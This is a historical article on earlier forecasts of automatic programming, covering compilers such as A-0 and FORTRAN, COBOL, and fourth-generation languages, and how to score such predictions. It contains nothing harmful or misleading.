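# Earlier predictions of automatic programming and self-improving AI, and how they fared

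## What was predicted and how a forecast can be scored

Automatic programming is the use of a machine to do work that human programmers do at the time. The meaning of the phrase has changed from decade to decade because, as machines took over one task, people applied the name to the next. Forecasts about it are as old as the modern computer. The mathematicians Herman Goldstine and John von Neumann published their reports on planning and coding for an electronic computer between April 1947 and August 1948, and they already expected part of this work to become routine. None of the stored-program computers they wrote for (machines that hold their instructions in memory) were operating yet, according to History of Information's *Goldstine & von Neumann Write the First Theoretical Discussion of Programming*.

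Between then and about 2010, before deep learning (training large, many-layered neural networks on data) dominated AI research, engineers and software vendors forecast that computers would soon write programs by themselves or make programmers unnecessary. A smaller group of mathematicians and futurists forecast machines that would improve their own intelligence without limit. Judging these forecasts requires knowing what programmers did at the time, what kind of claim each forecaster made, and what would have counted as success.

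### From a problem to a running program

A computer carries out a list of elementary instructions. Each one copies a number, does a single piece of arithmetic or determines which instruction comes next. Adams, Gill and Combelic (1954), in *Digital Computers Advanced Coding Techniques*, the notes for a week-long summer course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), divide the work of producing such a list and using it into eight steps. Suppose an engineer wants the average of 100 readings from a test:

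1. Analysing the problem: the engineer decides what the average is for and whether readings from a faulty gauge count.
2. Planning: she sets out the order of work, which is to start a total at zero, add the readings one at a time and divide by 100. Planners often drew this as a flow diagram, a set of boxes joined by arrows.
3. Coding: she turns the plan into instructions for a particular machine.
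4. Typing: someone punches the instructions into paper tape or cards.
5. Trying: the machine runs the program for the first time.
6. Debugging: she finds and corrects the mistakes.
7. Running: the machine processes the real readings.
8. Analysing the results: she decides what the average means for her design.

Adams and colleagues also printed the instruction code of a simplified teaching computer, which the MIT staff simulated on a larger machine called Whirlwind I. In that code, the engineer's plan could become these six instructions:

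| Instruction | Effect |
|---|---|
| ccf z1 | Copy the zero stored at z1 into the accumulator, the register where arithmetic takes place |
| rst 100 b | Set counter b to 0 and its limit to 100 |
| a1, add r1 b | Add the reading whose address is r1 plus the current value of counter b |
| jii a1 b | Raise counter b by 1 and, if it is still below 100, go back to the line labelled a1 |
| dby h1 | Divide the total by the 100 stored at h1 |
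| cci s1 | Copy the result into location s1 |

This was an easy code, designed so that students could write programs within a few days of first encountering a computer. Setting the limit in the second line to 99 would still give a wrong answer.

Adams and colleagues considered three of the eight steps (coding, typing and debugging) to be "essentially routine operations" that a computer could in principle take over. They called this automatic coding, and regarded simplifying or mechanising the planning as an aspect of automatic programming. Even debugging was only partly routine. Combelic agreed in discussion that the teaching system could not detect planning mistakes, so if the engineer wrongly included the faulty gauge, the machine would print a wrong average and no error message. Grace Hopper, who directed programming research for the makers of the UNIVAC computer, drew a similar boundary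 in *Automatic Coding for Digital Computers* (1955). She listed six stages and held that the computer could not assist with the first, analysis.

The wish to hand over the routine steps came from tedium and cost. In an earlier paper, *The Education of a Computer*, Hopper wrote that the novelty of inventing programs wears off and leaves the dull labour of writing and checking them. She added that vice-presidents and project directors notice the cost of programming once their company has paid for its computer.

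### Coding and programming in the 1950s

The distinction people once made between coding and programming matters for almost every early forecast. *The Myth of the Coder*, a historical article in *Communications of the ACM*, traces it to Goldstine and von Neumann. They divided the work into a mathematical stage, then drawing a flow diagram, then writing the instructions for each box of the diagram, and finally assigning memory locations and converting to binary. In the 1950s people generally used "programming" for the planning, including the flow diagram, and "coding" for translating the plan into machine instructions. Goldstine and von Neumann thought that with moderate experience, writing the instructions would become "a perfectly routine operation". Their model was the hand calculation of artillery tables at Aberdeen Proving Ground, a US Army site, where human computers did the arithmetic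 from step-by-step sheets that others had prepared.

The distinction between programming and coding described two activities well, but it mostly did not describe two separate jobs. When a visitor from an aircraft company asked UNIVAC in 1951 how many programmers and coders a machine needed, J. L. McPherson replied, "We do not distinguish between programmers and coders." At the 1954 MIT course, Adams asked how many of those present had a senior person draw the flow diagram and junior people code the blocks. About eight of the 50 raised their hands. One participant added that Douglas Aircraft followed this procedure strictly, with coders of high-school level. *The Myth of the Coder* also cites a 1959 US Department of Labor survey that listed 13 occupations in electronic data processing but had no entry for a person who turned flow charts into machine instructions.

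"Coding" had a narrower meaning in 1955 than it does now, when it means writing a program in any language and usually includes much of the planning. A forecaster who wrote in 1955 that machines would do the coding was predicting roughly what a compiler does, which is translate source code into another language, usually machine code.

### Four kinds of claim

Forecasters in this field made four kinds of claims and often combined them in a single talk or brochure. The simplest is that a tool will do a specific task, as when Adams and colleagues judged that a computer could take over coding. Anyone can check such a claim by running the tool on typical inputs and recording how much help people gave it.

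A claim about savings in time or money also specifies their size, such as programs in a tenth of the time or at half the price. It needs a baseline, and the choice of baseline can reverse the result. Adams and colleagues describe an MIT system by J. H. Laning and N. Zierler that accepted ordinary algebraic equations. One complicated set of differential equations took only a few hours to code and ran successfully the first time, but the computation took about six to eight times as long as it would have with the laboratory's usual system. The result would therefore have been a saving in programmers' hours but a loss in machine hours.

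Cost claims are also limited by the share of a project that a tool speeds up. If coding takes 30 of every 100 hours and a tool makes it ten times faster, coding shrinks to 3 hours and the project to 73, so the project is only 1.37 times faster. A vendor can therefore truthfully report a tenfold gain in coding while the customer sees a much smaller gain on the whole project. In general, if a share *s* of the work becomes *k* times faster, the whole becomes 1 / ((1 − *s*) + *s*/*k*) times faster. This cannot exceed 1 / (1 − *s*) however good the tool is, so the limit for a 30% share is about 1.43.

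Some forecasters went further and claimed that an occupation would disappear. A successful tool eliminates an occupation only if it automates nearly the whole job and cheaper programs do not lead people to order many more of them. Neither condition held for programmers in the 1950s, who usually did both the planning and the coding.

The most ambitious claim is that a machine will design a better version of itself without human help, and that version will then design a better one. This demands much more than a program that can operate on itself. In 1962 Tim Hart and Mike Levin at MIT wrote a Lisp compiler in Lisp, and the compiler translated its own source code into machine language without changing the design they had given it.

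Automatic coding fulfilled the first kind of claim and failed the third. FORTRAN, IBM's formula-translating language of 1957, and later compilers took over translating plans into machine instructions, but the number of people who wrote programs grew. In an early case described in the MIT notes, United Aircraft began using Speedcoding, an IBM system that let people write for the IBM 701 computer in a simpler code, in October 1953. About 100 "outsiders" used it in addition to the company's professional coders. A newcomer with no computer experience could usually learn the system and finish a first, small problem in about 15 hours, 12 of them in lectures. Zepcevski, in a doctoral dissertation on the history of programming methods, finds the same pattern on a larger scale. The English-like commands of FORTRAN and COBOL simplified programming, which opened the field to more software engineers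 and let them build more elaborate systems, so the work became more complex.

### What makes a forecast scoreable

A forecast can be scored if it has a defined event and a date or window, and if the person or organisation that made it is identifiable.

The predicted event should be one that two people who disagree about the technology would still agree had or had not happened once the time came. A prediction that a system will be "useful" does not meet this standard unless it specifies what counts as useful. Adams and colleagues wrote in 1954 that the ultimate test of an automatic coding system was whether its intended users found it useful, and that only use by several people over some months could show this. A forecaster could make this expectation checkable by predicting that, six months after installation, at least half of a computing centre's new programs will go through the system.

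A forecast's date can be a year or a range. A claim about a product already on sale needs no calendar date, because it can be checked over the product's working life. A forecast that says only "soon" or "some day" can never be refuted. A single outcome cannot prove a forecast with a stated probability wrong, but it counts more heavily against a confident forecast than a cautious one. One common measure squares the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so a lower score is better. If the event did not happen, a forecast of 90% scores 0.81 and a forecast of 50% scores 0.25.

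A forecast's author matters because a prediction attributed only to "experts" has no original context in which to look up what its terms meant.

Five verdicts cover the possible results:

- Met: the event happened within the window, in the sense that the forecaster's contemporaries would have given the words.
- Partly met: a substantial and separable part of the event happened within the window, or the whole of it happened in a narrower field than the forecaster named.
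- Missed: the window closed without the event. If the event came later, the verdict stays the same and the delay goes on record.
- Still open: the window has not closed and the event has not happened.
- Unscoreable: the forecast lacks a definite event, a date or window, or a traceable author.

A hypothetical example shows how much the verdict on a forecast depends on its wording. Suppose the manager of a company's computing centre makes a forecast in 1960. By December 1965, a compiler translates nine in ten of the centre's new programs. Staff write the rest directly in machine instructions to save running time, and the number of programmers has risen from 20 to 45.

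| What the manager wrote in 1960 | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "By the end of 1965 a compiler will translate most of our new programs." | Met | It translates nine in ten |
| "By the end of 1965 a compiler will translate all our new programs." | Partly met | One program in ten still bypasses it |
| "By the end of 1965 the machine will do most of our coding." | Met | In 1960 "coding" meant the translation into machine instructions |
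| "By the end of 1965 we will employ no programmers." | Missed | The centre employs 45 |
| "By 2050 we will employ no programmers." | Still open | The window has not closed |
| "Before long the machine will do the programmer's work." | Unscoreable | There is no date and no definite event |

Later readers are most likely to get the third row wrong. If "coding" had its present meaning, the manager's forecast would have been wrong, since 45 people were still writing programs.

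### Slogans and later paraphrases

Many well-known predictions reach later readers as slogans or paraphrases, and the originals are often weaker or narrower. One example is the forecast that computers would replace coders. *The Myth of the Coder* reports a search of 1950s trade magazines that found 28 uses of the word "coder" in three 1955 articles, all by Hopper and her team, which is 60% of all the uses between 1954 and 1960. It concludes that Hopper's promotion of automatic coding created the impression of a separate job, which the computer could then take over. Word counts in magazines are indirect evidence about employment, but the reply from UNIVAC and the 1959 survey support the same conclusion, and Hopper conceded that nobody had ever clearly made the distinction. Scoring this forecast as "met" would therefore mean very little, because few people held the job.

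Hopper's wording also varied. In one passage she listed "the replacement of the coder by the computer" as the great advantage of automatic coding. In another she was more careful: "It may, someday, replace the coder or release him to become a programmer." Quoting only the first passage turns a hedged expectation into a flat prediction. Small changes also appear in careful work. The MIT notes record about eight raised hands among 50 people, while *The Myth of the Coder* gives eight out of more than 50.

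Scoring a quoted forecast requires finding the earliest dated text and reading the passage around the quotation to check whether the speaker attached a condition or was describing a product for sale. If nobody can find the original, the forecast cannot be scored, even if the quotation is famous.

### The waves of forecasts

The first wave is the best documented. In *The Early Development of Programming Languages*, Knuth and Trabb Pardo trace it from Plankalkül, Konrad Zuse's 1945 notation for programs, to the FORTRAN project of 1954 to 1957. The later waves overlapped, so the periods below are approximate.

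| Period | Wave |
|---|---|
| 1945 to about 1960 | Automatic coding and the first compilers |
| From the 1960s | Self-improving machines |
| Late 1960s to 1980s | Program synthesis from logic and from stored programming knowledge |
| 1970s to 1990s | Fourth-generation languages |
| 1980s to 1990s | CASE (computer-aided software engineering) tools |
| 1993 to 2010 | Dates for seed AI (an AI built to improve its own design) and the singularity |
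| From 2001 | Model-driven architecture |
| 2010s | Low-code platforms |

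## Automatic coding with FORTRAN, COBOL and the first compilers

Most of the people who predicted in the 1950s that computers would take over coding were building systems to do it, so users tested their claims within a few years. Some of these forecasters later wrote frankly about the results.

### Hopper's A-0 and A-2

Grace Hopper wrote her first compiler, A-0, between October 1951 and May 1952. Programmers on the UNIVAC kept a stock of subroutines, tested pieces of code for jobs such as calculating a sine, and copied them by hand from one program into another. Because each subroutine began at line 0, they had to add its new starting position to every address inside it. Hopper recalled in her *Keynote Address* (1978) to a conference on the history of programming languages that programmers were "lousy adders" and "lousy copyists" who would turn a 4 into an A or a B into a 13.

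A-0 did the copying and adding by machine. Hopper's 1952 paper, *The Education of a Computer*, contains a worked example, the formula y = e^(−x²) sin cx. The mathematician first broke it by hand into operations for which the library had subroutines:

1. u = x²
2. U = e^(−u)
3. v = cx
4. V = sin v
5. y = UV

For each operation she wrote a line giving the subroutine's call-number (a short code such as "amc" for multiplication by a constant), the operation's number, and numbers standing for its arguments and results. Further lines stepped x through its range, printed the answers and stopped the machine.

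The compiler then worked through the lines in order. For each one, it found the subroutine in the library, copied it into the new program, shifted its addresses, added instructions to bring in the arguments and carry away the results, and recorded where the subroutine began. That record made it easy to jump back to an earlier operation. The position of a later operation was still unknown, so Hopper handled forward jumps with an idea she took from a pass in basketball. The program first jumped to a reserved area at the end of memory. When the compiler reached the later operation, it filled in a second jump from the reserved area to that operation.

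A-0's work was closer to what programmers now call linking than to translating a language. The abstract of the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Captain Grace Hopper* (1980) describes A-0 as the first compiler, which is fair only in the 1952 sense of the word. Hopper chose the name "compiler" because the program pulled items out of a library and compiled them, and she told the 1978 conference that A-0 was not a compiler as people then used the term.

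Its successor A-2 gained a shorter input code of twelve characters per instruction, in which ADD 00X 00Y 00Z meant "add x to y to give z". In 1955 Hopper reported that A-2 had produced some finished and checked programs in three minutes, while others had taken as long as eighteen. She also reported that the library was incomplete and that A-2 sometimes wasted computer time because its programs did all their arithmetic in floating decimal, which tracks the decimal point for each number.

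Hopper's forecasts became more modest between 1952 and 1955. In 1952 she wrote, "Stated bluntly, the compiling routine is the programmer", and expected the human programmer to return to being a mathematician. Her example does not support so broad a statement, because the compiler took over only nine clerical services and the mathematician still had to choose the operations and their order. In 1955 she said that coding and debugging had taken only 15% of preparation time, while analysis, programming and defining the problem had taken the other 85%. On those figures, even perfect automatic coding would have made preparation only about 1.18 times faster. She added that nobody could yet walk up to a computer, say "write my payroll checks" and push a button.

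### Algebraic input and the slowdown

Laning and Zierler's MIT system accepted algebraic equations, so programmers no longer had to break formulas up themselves. Variables were single letters with at most one subscript, and users called functions by catalogue number. The system turned each expression into a subroutine and stored it on a magnetic drum. John Backus, who led the FORTRAN project at IBM, regarded it as the world's first working algebraic compiler, although Knuth and Trabb Pardo consider Alick Glennie's AUTOCODE the first. Laning and Zierler designed the system when MIT's Whirlwind computer had only 1,024 storage cells. Backus estimated that this slowed programs by a factor of about ten, while the MIT course notes gave a factor of six to eight.

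The early systems generally slowed their machines by a factor of five or ten, as Backus recalled in *The History of FORTRAN I, II, and III* (1978). The computers had no built-in floating-point arithmetic, so the systems did it in subroutines, which took up most of the running time. The time they wasted on loops and addresses hardly mattered by comparison.

IBM's next large computer, the 704, did floating-point arithmetic in hardware, about ten times faster. Suppose a program needs 100 seconds of floating-point work, and an automatic system's code spends 15 seconds on loops and addresses where a good programmer's code would spend 5. The automatic version takes 115 seconds instead of 105, about a tenth longer. If the arithmetic takes only 10 seconds, the times are 25 and 15, and the automatic version takes two-thirds longer. A compiler for the 704 therefore had to handle loops and addresses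 nearly as well as a person did.

Few programmers thought this possible. Backus (1976) called programming in the early 1950s "a black art", and wrote in 1978 that experience with the slow systems had convinced programmers that nobody could automate efficient programming. Hopper remembered similar resistance. She took 200 copies of her 1952 paper to a conference in Pittsburgh and carried about 100 of them home.

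Backus also blamed publicity. He wrote that "visionaries" had spread the word that their systems had "almost human abilities to understand the language and needs of the user". On closer inspection, he said, such a system was often a "complex, exception-ridden performer of clerical tasks" that was inefficient and hard to use. He named nobody, but Hopper's 1952 paper has some of this tone. She credited UNIVAC with the mathematical education of a college sophomore and wrote that it "does not make mistakes". By 1955, however, she was calling the computer "an extremely fast moron".

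### What IBM promised in 1954

Backus proposed FORTRAN to his manager in late 1953. His group's Preliminary Report, dated 10 November 1954, contains the best-known forecast of the period: "FORTRAN should virtually eliminate coding and debugging". The forecast is part of a cost calculation that divided each dollar spent on solving an average problem into four parts.

| Expense | Share of each dollar with hand coding | Share left if the forecast held |
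|---|---|---|
| Analysis and programming | Under 25 cents | Under 25 cents |
| Staff time for coding and debugging | Over 25 cents | Almost nothing |
| Machine time for debugging | About 25 cents | Almost nothing |
| Machine time for running | About 25 cents | About 25 cents |
| Total | One dollar | Under 50 cents |

From this the group concluded that FORTRAN would cut the cost of solving problems by more than half. It also expected FORTRAN to nearly double a computer's useful output, because debugging took up about half of usable machine time. Total elapsed time would fall to a small fraction of what it had been, since coding and debugging usually accounted for more than three-quarters of it.

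The first row shows how limited the promise was. IBM expected people to keep doing the analysis and programming, at the same expense as before. Quoting the sentence as a promise to eliminate programming, in today's sense of the word, greatly overstates the claim.

The calculation also depended on the running cost in the last row. IBM stated that compiled programs would run in about the same time as hand-coded ones, but Backus later admitted that this was a matter "more of faith than of knowledge". If compiled programs had run five times slower, as they did with the earlier systems, running would have cost $1.25 instead of 25 cents. The total would have been as much as $1.50, which was more than the cost of the hand coding that FORTRAN replaced.

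In late 1954 and early 1955 Backus and two colleagues presented the plan to IBM customers who had ordered a 704. Most listeners were sceptical because, in Backus's opinion, they had heard too many glowing descriptions of clumsy systems. They mainly doubted that the compiled programs would be efficient. The group told them that the compiler would be ready in about six months, and kept giving that estimate until it finished the compiler more than two years later, in April 1957.

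### Why programmers accepted the compiler

Backus's group believed that FORTRAN's acceptance would be in serious danger if its programs ran only half as fast as hand-coded ones, so the group put most of its effort into the translator and treated designing the language as the easy part.

The FORTRAN compiler had to generate efficient code for tables of numbers. The position in memory of the element A(I,J), in row I and column J, depends on I plus the product of J and the column length. A simple compiler would do that multiplication at every reference, whereas a good programmer stepping through the table would add a constant to the previous address. Robert Nelson and Irving Ziller wrote the part of the compiler that found such references inside DO loops, which repeat a group of steps, and replaced the multiplication with an addition. Lois Haibt wrote a part that simulated the flow of the compiled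 program to estimate how often each block would run. Sheldon Best's part used those estimates to allocate the 704's three index registers, the special storage for such addresses.

The FORTRAN compiler took about 18 person-years to write and contained some 25,000 instructions. Backus recalled that the code it produced often astonished the group that wrote it, and he claimed that no other compiler handled loops and tables as well until the mid-to-late 1960s.

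*The FORTRAN Automatic Coding System* (Backus, Beeber and colleagues, 1957) describes a programmer who took a one-day course, spent some more time with the manual, and then wrote a job in four hours as 47 FORTRAN statements. The 704 compiled them in six minutes into about 1,000 instructions. He estimated that coding the job by hand might have taken three days, plus an unknown time for debugging, and would not have given a noticeably faster program. By that estimate, assuming eight-hour days, FORTRAN cut coding time by a factor of about six.

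The example is weak evidence for the usual saving. Nobody did the job by hand to check the estimate, and the group conceded that a single case chosen by a system's own designers is seldom a good measure of its usefulness. The example also produced about 21 instructions per statement, whereas Backus, in *Automatic Programming* (1958), put the average at seven, not counting subroutines.

An April 1958 survey of 26 installations with a 704 computer found that over half of them used FORTRAN for more than half of their problems. By late 1958 about 60 installations were equipped to use it, and reports indicated that it was producing more than half of the machine instructions for their 66 computers. Users found that FORTRAN programs ran about as fast as hand-coded ones. Backus believed that the widespread use of such languages would have been seriously delayed otherwise.

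### Scoring the FORTRAN claims

IBM set no date for most of its 1954 claims, so the test here is FORTRAN's first two years of use.

| Claim | Verdict |
|---|---|
| FORTRAN will virtually eliminate coding | Met |
| FORTRAN will virtually eliminate debugging | Missed |
| Problems will cost less than half as much to solve | Partly met |
| A much wider range of people will be able to use the 704 | Partly met |

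The compiler did nearly all the coding, in the 1954 sense of the word, for a problem written in FORTRAN. Many programs still bypassed it, and the language could not express some operations, so Ziller designed a further version, FORTRAN III, that let programmers mix machine instructions with FORTRAN statements. IBM's predictions, however, were about what the system would do for those who used it, and for them the predictions came true.

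Backus wrote in 1978 that his group had been "hopelessly optimistic" about debugging. The Preliminary Report made no special provision for locating errors in formulas and suggested that users check a program by working back from the formulas to the original problem. The first version distributed to customers was likewise weak at detecting mistakes in the use of the language. The 1957 example gave wrong output on its first run, and the programmer had to find and rewrite a faulty statement. In April 1957 a group at the Westinghouse Bettis laboratory received an unlabelled deck of cards, guessed that it was FORTRAN and tried to compile a program. The first attempt produced a message about a missing comma. After that, the program printed 28 pages of correct results, with a few errors in their layout.

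Hopper had explained in 1955 that a checked compiler working with checked subroutines would add no coding errors of its own, but could not detect mistakes in the logic of the original statement. IBM in effect treated such mistakes as negligible in its forecast. In 1957 Backus's group described a more modest goal of cutting the coding and debugging task to less than one-fifth of its former size.

The best evidence on cost comes from the Service Bureau Corporation, an IBM subsidiary that did a lot of contract programming and kept careful records of staff and machine time. Its average cost per debugged instruction with FORTRAN was about a quarter of that with symbolic machine code. Programs for the same job were about the same length either way, so Backus concluded that FORTRAN had cut the cost of programming and debugging by a factor of about four.

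He estimated that programming and debugging usually made up between half and three-quarters of the total cost under hand coding. At the lower share, a problem that had cost a dollar would cost 62.5 cents with FORTRAN (50 for everything else and 12.5 for programming and debugging), and at the higher share about 44 cents. IBM's "less than half" was therefore right only where programming and debugging had made up more than two-thirds of the total. The comparison was also between different jobs, so it overstates the saving if the FORTRAN jobs were easier. Compiling also used machine time, and Backus later called the time spent on it the most obvious defect of FORTRAN II, the 1958 version, for many users.

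IBM expected FORTRAN to widen access to programming because much of what a FORTRAN programmer needed to know was ordinary mathematics. Scientists and engineers used it for weather prediction, reactor design and the analysis of X-ray diffraction, and about 265 installations of IBM's smaller 650 computer asked for a version. Backus did not know how much those installations used it, and the 1958 survey counted installations and problems, not people. The evidence supports wider access for people already comfortable with mathematical notation, a group that excluded most of the staff who processed payrolls and inventories.

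### FLOW-MATIC and COBOL

Hopper proposed a second kind of language for those staff. By her account, she recommended in a December 1953 report to her management that mathematical programs be written in mathematical notation and data-processing programs in English statements. Management replied that computers could not understand English words. She answered that she never expected a computer to understand anything, only to compare patterns of bits. Her group examined more than 500 data-processing programs and found that about 30 verbs covered what the programs did.

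The group then built a small trial compiler that could handle about 20 statements. It accepted instructions such as COMPARE PRODUCT #A WITH PRODUCT #B, followed by IF GREATER, GO TO OPERATION 10. To impress management, the group replaced the English words with French ones and then with German ones, and the compiler still worked. Hopper recalled that this alarmed her managers, and that her group needed four months to assure them that the compiler would use only English. She told the story in a humorous speech more than 20 years later, so its details should be treated with some caution, but its account of how the system worked is correct. Each verb led the compiler to a routine for that type of sentence, and any other word would have worked as well. The company later sold the full system as FLOW-MATIC.

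Hopper had also seen that an English name was not enough to define a business calculation. "Sin x" means the same thing everywhere, but in 1955 she predicted that "gross-pay" would probably need a different subroutine at every installation, because every employer calculated it differently.

Computer manufacturers and users met at the Pentagon in May 1959 and agreed to develop a common language for business programs, which became COBOL. Six people from IBM, RCA and Sylvania wrote the specification by the end of the year, and the project's executive committee approved it in January 1960. Hopper, whom later writers sometimes call the mother of COBOL, advised the committee but did not write the specification. The Computer History Museum describes her FLOW-MATIC language as the major predecessor of COBOL.

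The designers intended COBOL for novice programmers to use and managers to read. They expected its use of English, a basic conclusion of the Pentagon meeting, to make it readable to managers. The committee did not record its reasons for some decisions, so part of the evidence about its aims comes from members' recollections.

A more ambitious hope was that business people would write the programs themselves. According to a review of Nathan Ensmenger's history of computing occupations in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2013), programming languages in general were supposed to let users bypass the "computer boys", the specialists whom managers found expensive and hard to control. An IBM advertisement for a later language, PL/I, featured a "Susie Meyer" who could use it despite having no programming experience. The reviewer notes that the expectations were inconsistent, since the same languages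 were supposed to replace skilled programmers and also help them with the difficulties of large software projects. The review concludes that the languages fell short.

COBOL's designers hoped that managers would read programs written in it. Shneiderman's *The Relationship Between COBOL and Computer Science* (1985) explains that this was difficult because a program's meaning is at least as hard to follow as its wording. A manager can read IF GREATER, GO TO OPERATION 10 as English without knowing why the two product numbers need comparing or what operation 10 does. English punctuation also caused trouble. A full stop ended the effect of a COBOL IF statement, and even programmers often missed it when they read or wrote code. By Shneiderman's account, the designers' hope was not fulfilled, although he describes no test in which managers tried to read programs.

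The expectation about novices was partly met. Within a few years of COBOL's release, successful introductory books had appeared and beginners could learn the language. But the people who wrote COBOL for a living became a large new community of professional data-processing programmers, and Shneiderman credits the language with much of the expansion of business computing that increased demand for them. He also disputes the view, common among computer scientists, that their work was simple, arguing that nobody who had written a serious payroll program would call it that.

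## Fourth-generation languages and application development without programmers

Professionals still did business programming after COBOL was introduced. From the late 1960s, software companies tried to bypass them with tools that let a person describe the report, query or form she wanted and left the system to work out the steps. James Martin, a consultant and prolific writer on computing, formally named these tools fourth-generation languages (4GLs) in his 1981 book *Application Development Without Programmers*. The three earlier generations were machine code, assembly language and languages such as COBOL.

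### Stating the result instead of the steps

*'Programming' by End Users* (1981), an article for data-processing managers in the newsletter EDP Analyzer, explained how non-procedural languages differ from COBOL. A COBOL programmer must tell the computer how to do the work, step by step, whereas the user of a non-procedural language mainly tells it what to do, because the language's makers have already programmed the steps.

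Suppose a company keeps a file of sales in which each record holds a region and an amount, and a manager wants the total for each region. In SQL, a query language for databases, one statement is enough:

`SELECT region, SUM(amount) FROM sales GROUP BY region ORDER BY region`

A traditional COBOL program for the same report has to spell out these steps:

1. Describe the sales file, a sorting file and the printed report, giving the length and type of every field.
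2. Sort the sales records by region.
3. Read the first record, remember its region and set the total to zero.
4. Add the record's amount to the total and read the next record.
5. If the region is the same, go back to step 4. If it has changed, print the old region and its total, remember the new region, set the total to zero and go back to step 4.
6. When the records run out, print the total for the last region.
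7. Throughout, count the printed lines and start a new page with fresh headings when one fills up.

A programmer who forgets step 6 loses the last region from the report. One who forgets step 2 may print "North" five times, each with part of its total. The person who writes the query can't make either mistake, because the system chooses how to compute the totals. It might sort the records, or read the file once and keep a running total for each region. But the person can still ask for the wrong thing, for instance by overlooking that the file includes cancelled orders.

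Martin compared languages using what he called the Engineer's Problem, which was to give a 6% raise to engineers whose job ratings averaged 7 or better. His COBOL solution filled a dozen pages, and a solution in MARK IV, a file-management product from 1967, filled a page or two. Nicholas Rawlings solved it with a single statement in NOMAD, a 4GL that customers used over a time-sharing network.

### Generators of the 1970s

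Non-procedural tools were already common when Martin wrote. EDP Analyzer's *Progress Toward Easier Programming* (1975) reported that query languages had almost completely replaced COBOL for one-off reports at many sites. RPG II, a language for small systems, had displaced COBOL at small and medium-sized installations.

Other products generated COBOL for professional programmers. National Steel and Shipbuilding in San Diego found that producing a program with a generator called WORK TEN took about 60–65% of the time needed to write and debug the same program in COBOL. The figure is one customer's average, and the company said that programmers who already knew COBOL used the tool best.

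The Arizona Bank learned that generated code can be hard to maintain. It had bought a system written in a fourth-generation language but received only the generated COBOL, and its programmers struggled with the data names and the file-matching code. For its next system, it insisted on getting the generator and the original source as well.

Forecasts were already claiming more than the products could do. The abstract of *Programming is a part time job* (1975) rejects a prediction that applications programmers would be extinct in five years. They were not, but the abstract attributes the prediction only to "some", so the failure can't be scored against any particular forecaster.

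### Martin's argument

Martin based his argument on cost, since computers had become cheaper than people. *Application development without programmers*, Simon Willison's blog post about the book, quotes the preface, in which Martin wrote that application development had changed little for 20 years and that non-procedural languages would now "change the entire fabric of DP [data processing] development". He wrote that the number of programmers per computer was falling so quickly that most future computers would have to work "at least in part without programmers".

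A hypothetical example shows why this worried managers. If a programmer earns $30,000 a year, employing her for one year adds 3% to the bill for a $1 million computer but doubles the bill for a $30,000 one.

Even if computers outnumber programmers, it does not follow that users would have to develop their own applications, because they can buy copies of programs written by someone else.

EDP Analyzer made the case from the viewpoint of managers with too much work. Users waited months or years for a new system and kept asking for more, and demand for programmers and analysts exceeded supply. The newsletter described two remedies, making these specialists more productive and turning other employees into part-time programmers.

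Its best example of the second was at Scholastic, a publisher of classroom magazines. The vice-president for market research had used NOMAD since late 1976. When the sales manager wanted reports from the logs of sales visits, the vice-president defined the data file in a few hours, clerks typed in the logs, and the two men adjusted the reports at a terminal until they were useful. This took less than a week. The vice-president thought conventional programming would probably have taken months, even if the reports had been fully defined at the start.

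He had once run the company's data processing, so he was not a typical user. He also limited his claim to cases where the data are fixed and the processing logic is straightforward. Dart Industries, which owned Tupperware and Duracell, also began its training in the 4GL FOCUS with people who had computer experience, and three in-house consultants wrote 20 standard report programs for them.

Such users needed help and machine time. A month later EDP Analyzer (1981) described an information centre at IBM Canada where eleven analysts helped more than 800 users, who accounted for a quarter of the company's computer usage. The newsletter had also warned that the backlog of requests might grow, because people who get more computing tend to want more.

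### The Last One

The Last One, a 1981 product from Somerset, England, generated programs in BASIC. David Tebbutt (1981) described it in an article of the same name in *Personal Computer World*, the magazine he edited. The user first defined the files, giving the name, size and type of each field, then built a flowchart by choosing steps from menus, such as "Input from console" or an unconditional branch to another step. The program prompted the user for missing details, including the fields to enter, the key for searching a file and the arithmetic.

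The Last One then produced two versions of the program, one that followed the user's structure exactly and one that it rearranged for efficiency, tested both and kept the better one. Most of the programs Tebbutt saw took five or six minutes to generate and were 100 to 200 lines long. If the user later changed a file's layout, The Last One regenerated every program that used the file. According to Tebbutt (1981), in *Development of The Last One*, the first six versions had only joined pre-written modules together, and David James, the inventor, switched to generating code in September 1980.

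James chose the name because he meant the software to be "the last human-produced program that needs to be written", as quoted in *Sixty-five years of "no more programmers"* (2026), an essay by a university computing teacher. Tebbutt called the output "absolutely bug free", but added that if a program did not work, the fault would lie in the logic of its design. Hopper had said much the same about her compilers in 1955.

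Users of The Last One picked branches from a menu, so they still decided how the program proceeded. By EDP Analyzer's definition, that made it closer to COBOL than to NOMAD, with menus in place of typing. Tebbutt wrote that it was clearly aimed, for the moment, at system designers and analyst-programmers. The developers planned a separate book to teach everyone else how to analyse a problem, and there was talk of special versions for architects, scientists and games.

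The Last One was useful for certain programs, mainly business applications, but people went on writing the rest, so its slogan proved wrong. Tebbutt more cautiously predicted that cheaper programs would expand the market and thereby improve the job prospects of data-processing staff.

### Comparisons with COBOL

By the mid-1980s some observers had grown tired of the claims made for fourth-generation languages. INPUT's *Fourth Generation Languages Update* (1985), a consultancy report subtitled "Potential Unrealized", called them "all too familiar" to anyone who knew the history of programming languages. Measurements came later in the 1980s, mainly from three studies by Misra and Jalics, Matos and Jalics, and Verner and Tate.

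Misra and Jalics (1988), in *Third-generation versus fourth-generation software development*, built the same application with two 4GL tools for personal computers, dBase III and PC/Focus, and in COBOL as a benchmark. They compared development effort, code size and performance, and found that the 4GLs did well in some respects and fell short in others. *An experimental analysis of the performance of fourth generation tools on PCs* also compared several 4GL tools with equivalent COBOL programs.

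In one of the three studies, the 4GL source code was 29–39% shorter than the COBOL. Roger Clarke, in a history of software generations, notes a common view that programmers produced a similar number of lines a day in any language. By that rough rule, coding would be about 1.4 to 1.6 times faster, close to the shipbuilder's experience with WORK TEN. If coding took 30 of every 100 project hours, the shorter code would save 9 to 12 hours.

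This is much less than the Engineer's Problem suggests, where one statement replaced a dozen pages. Martin's problem involved only selecting and updating records, which 4GLs had built-in operations for. A complete application also contains input checks, calculations and exceptions that somebody has to write out in any language.

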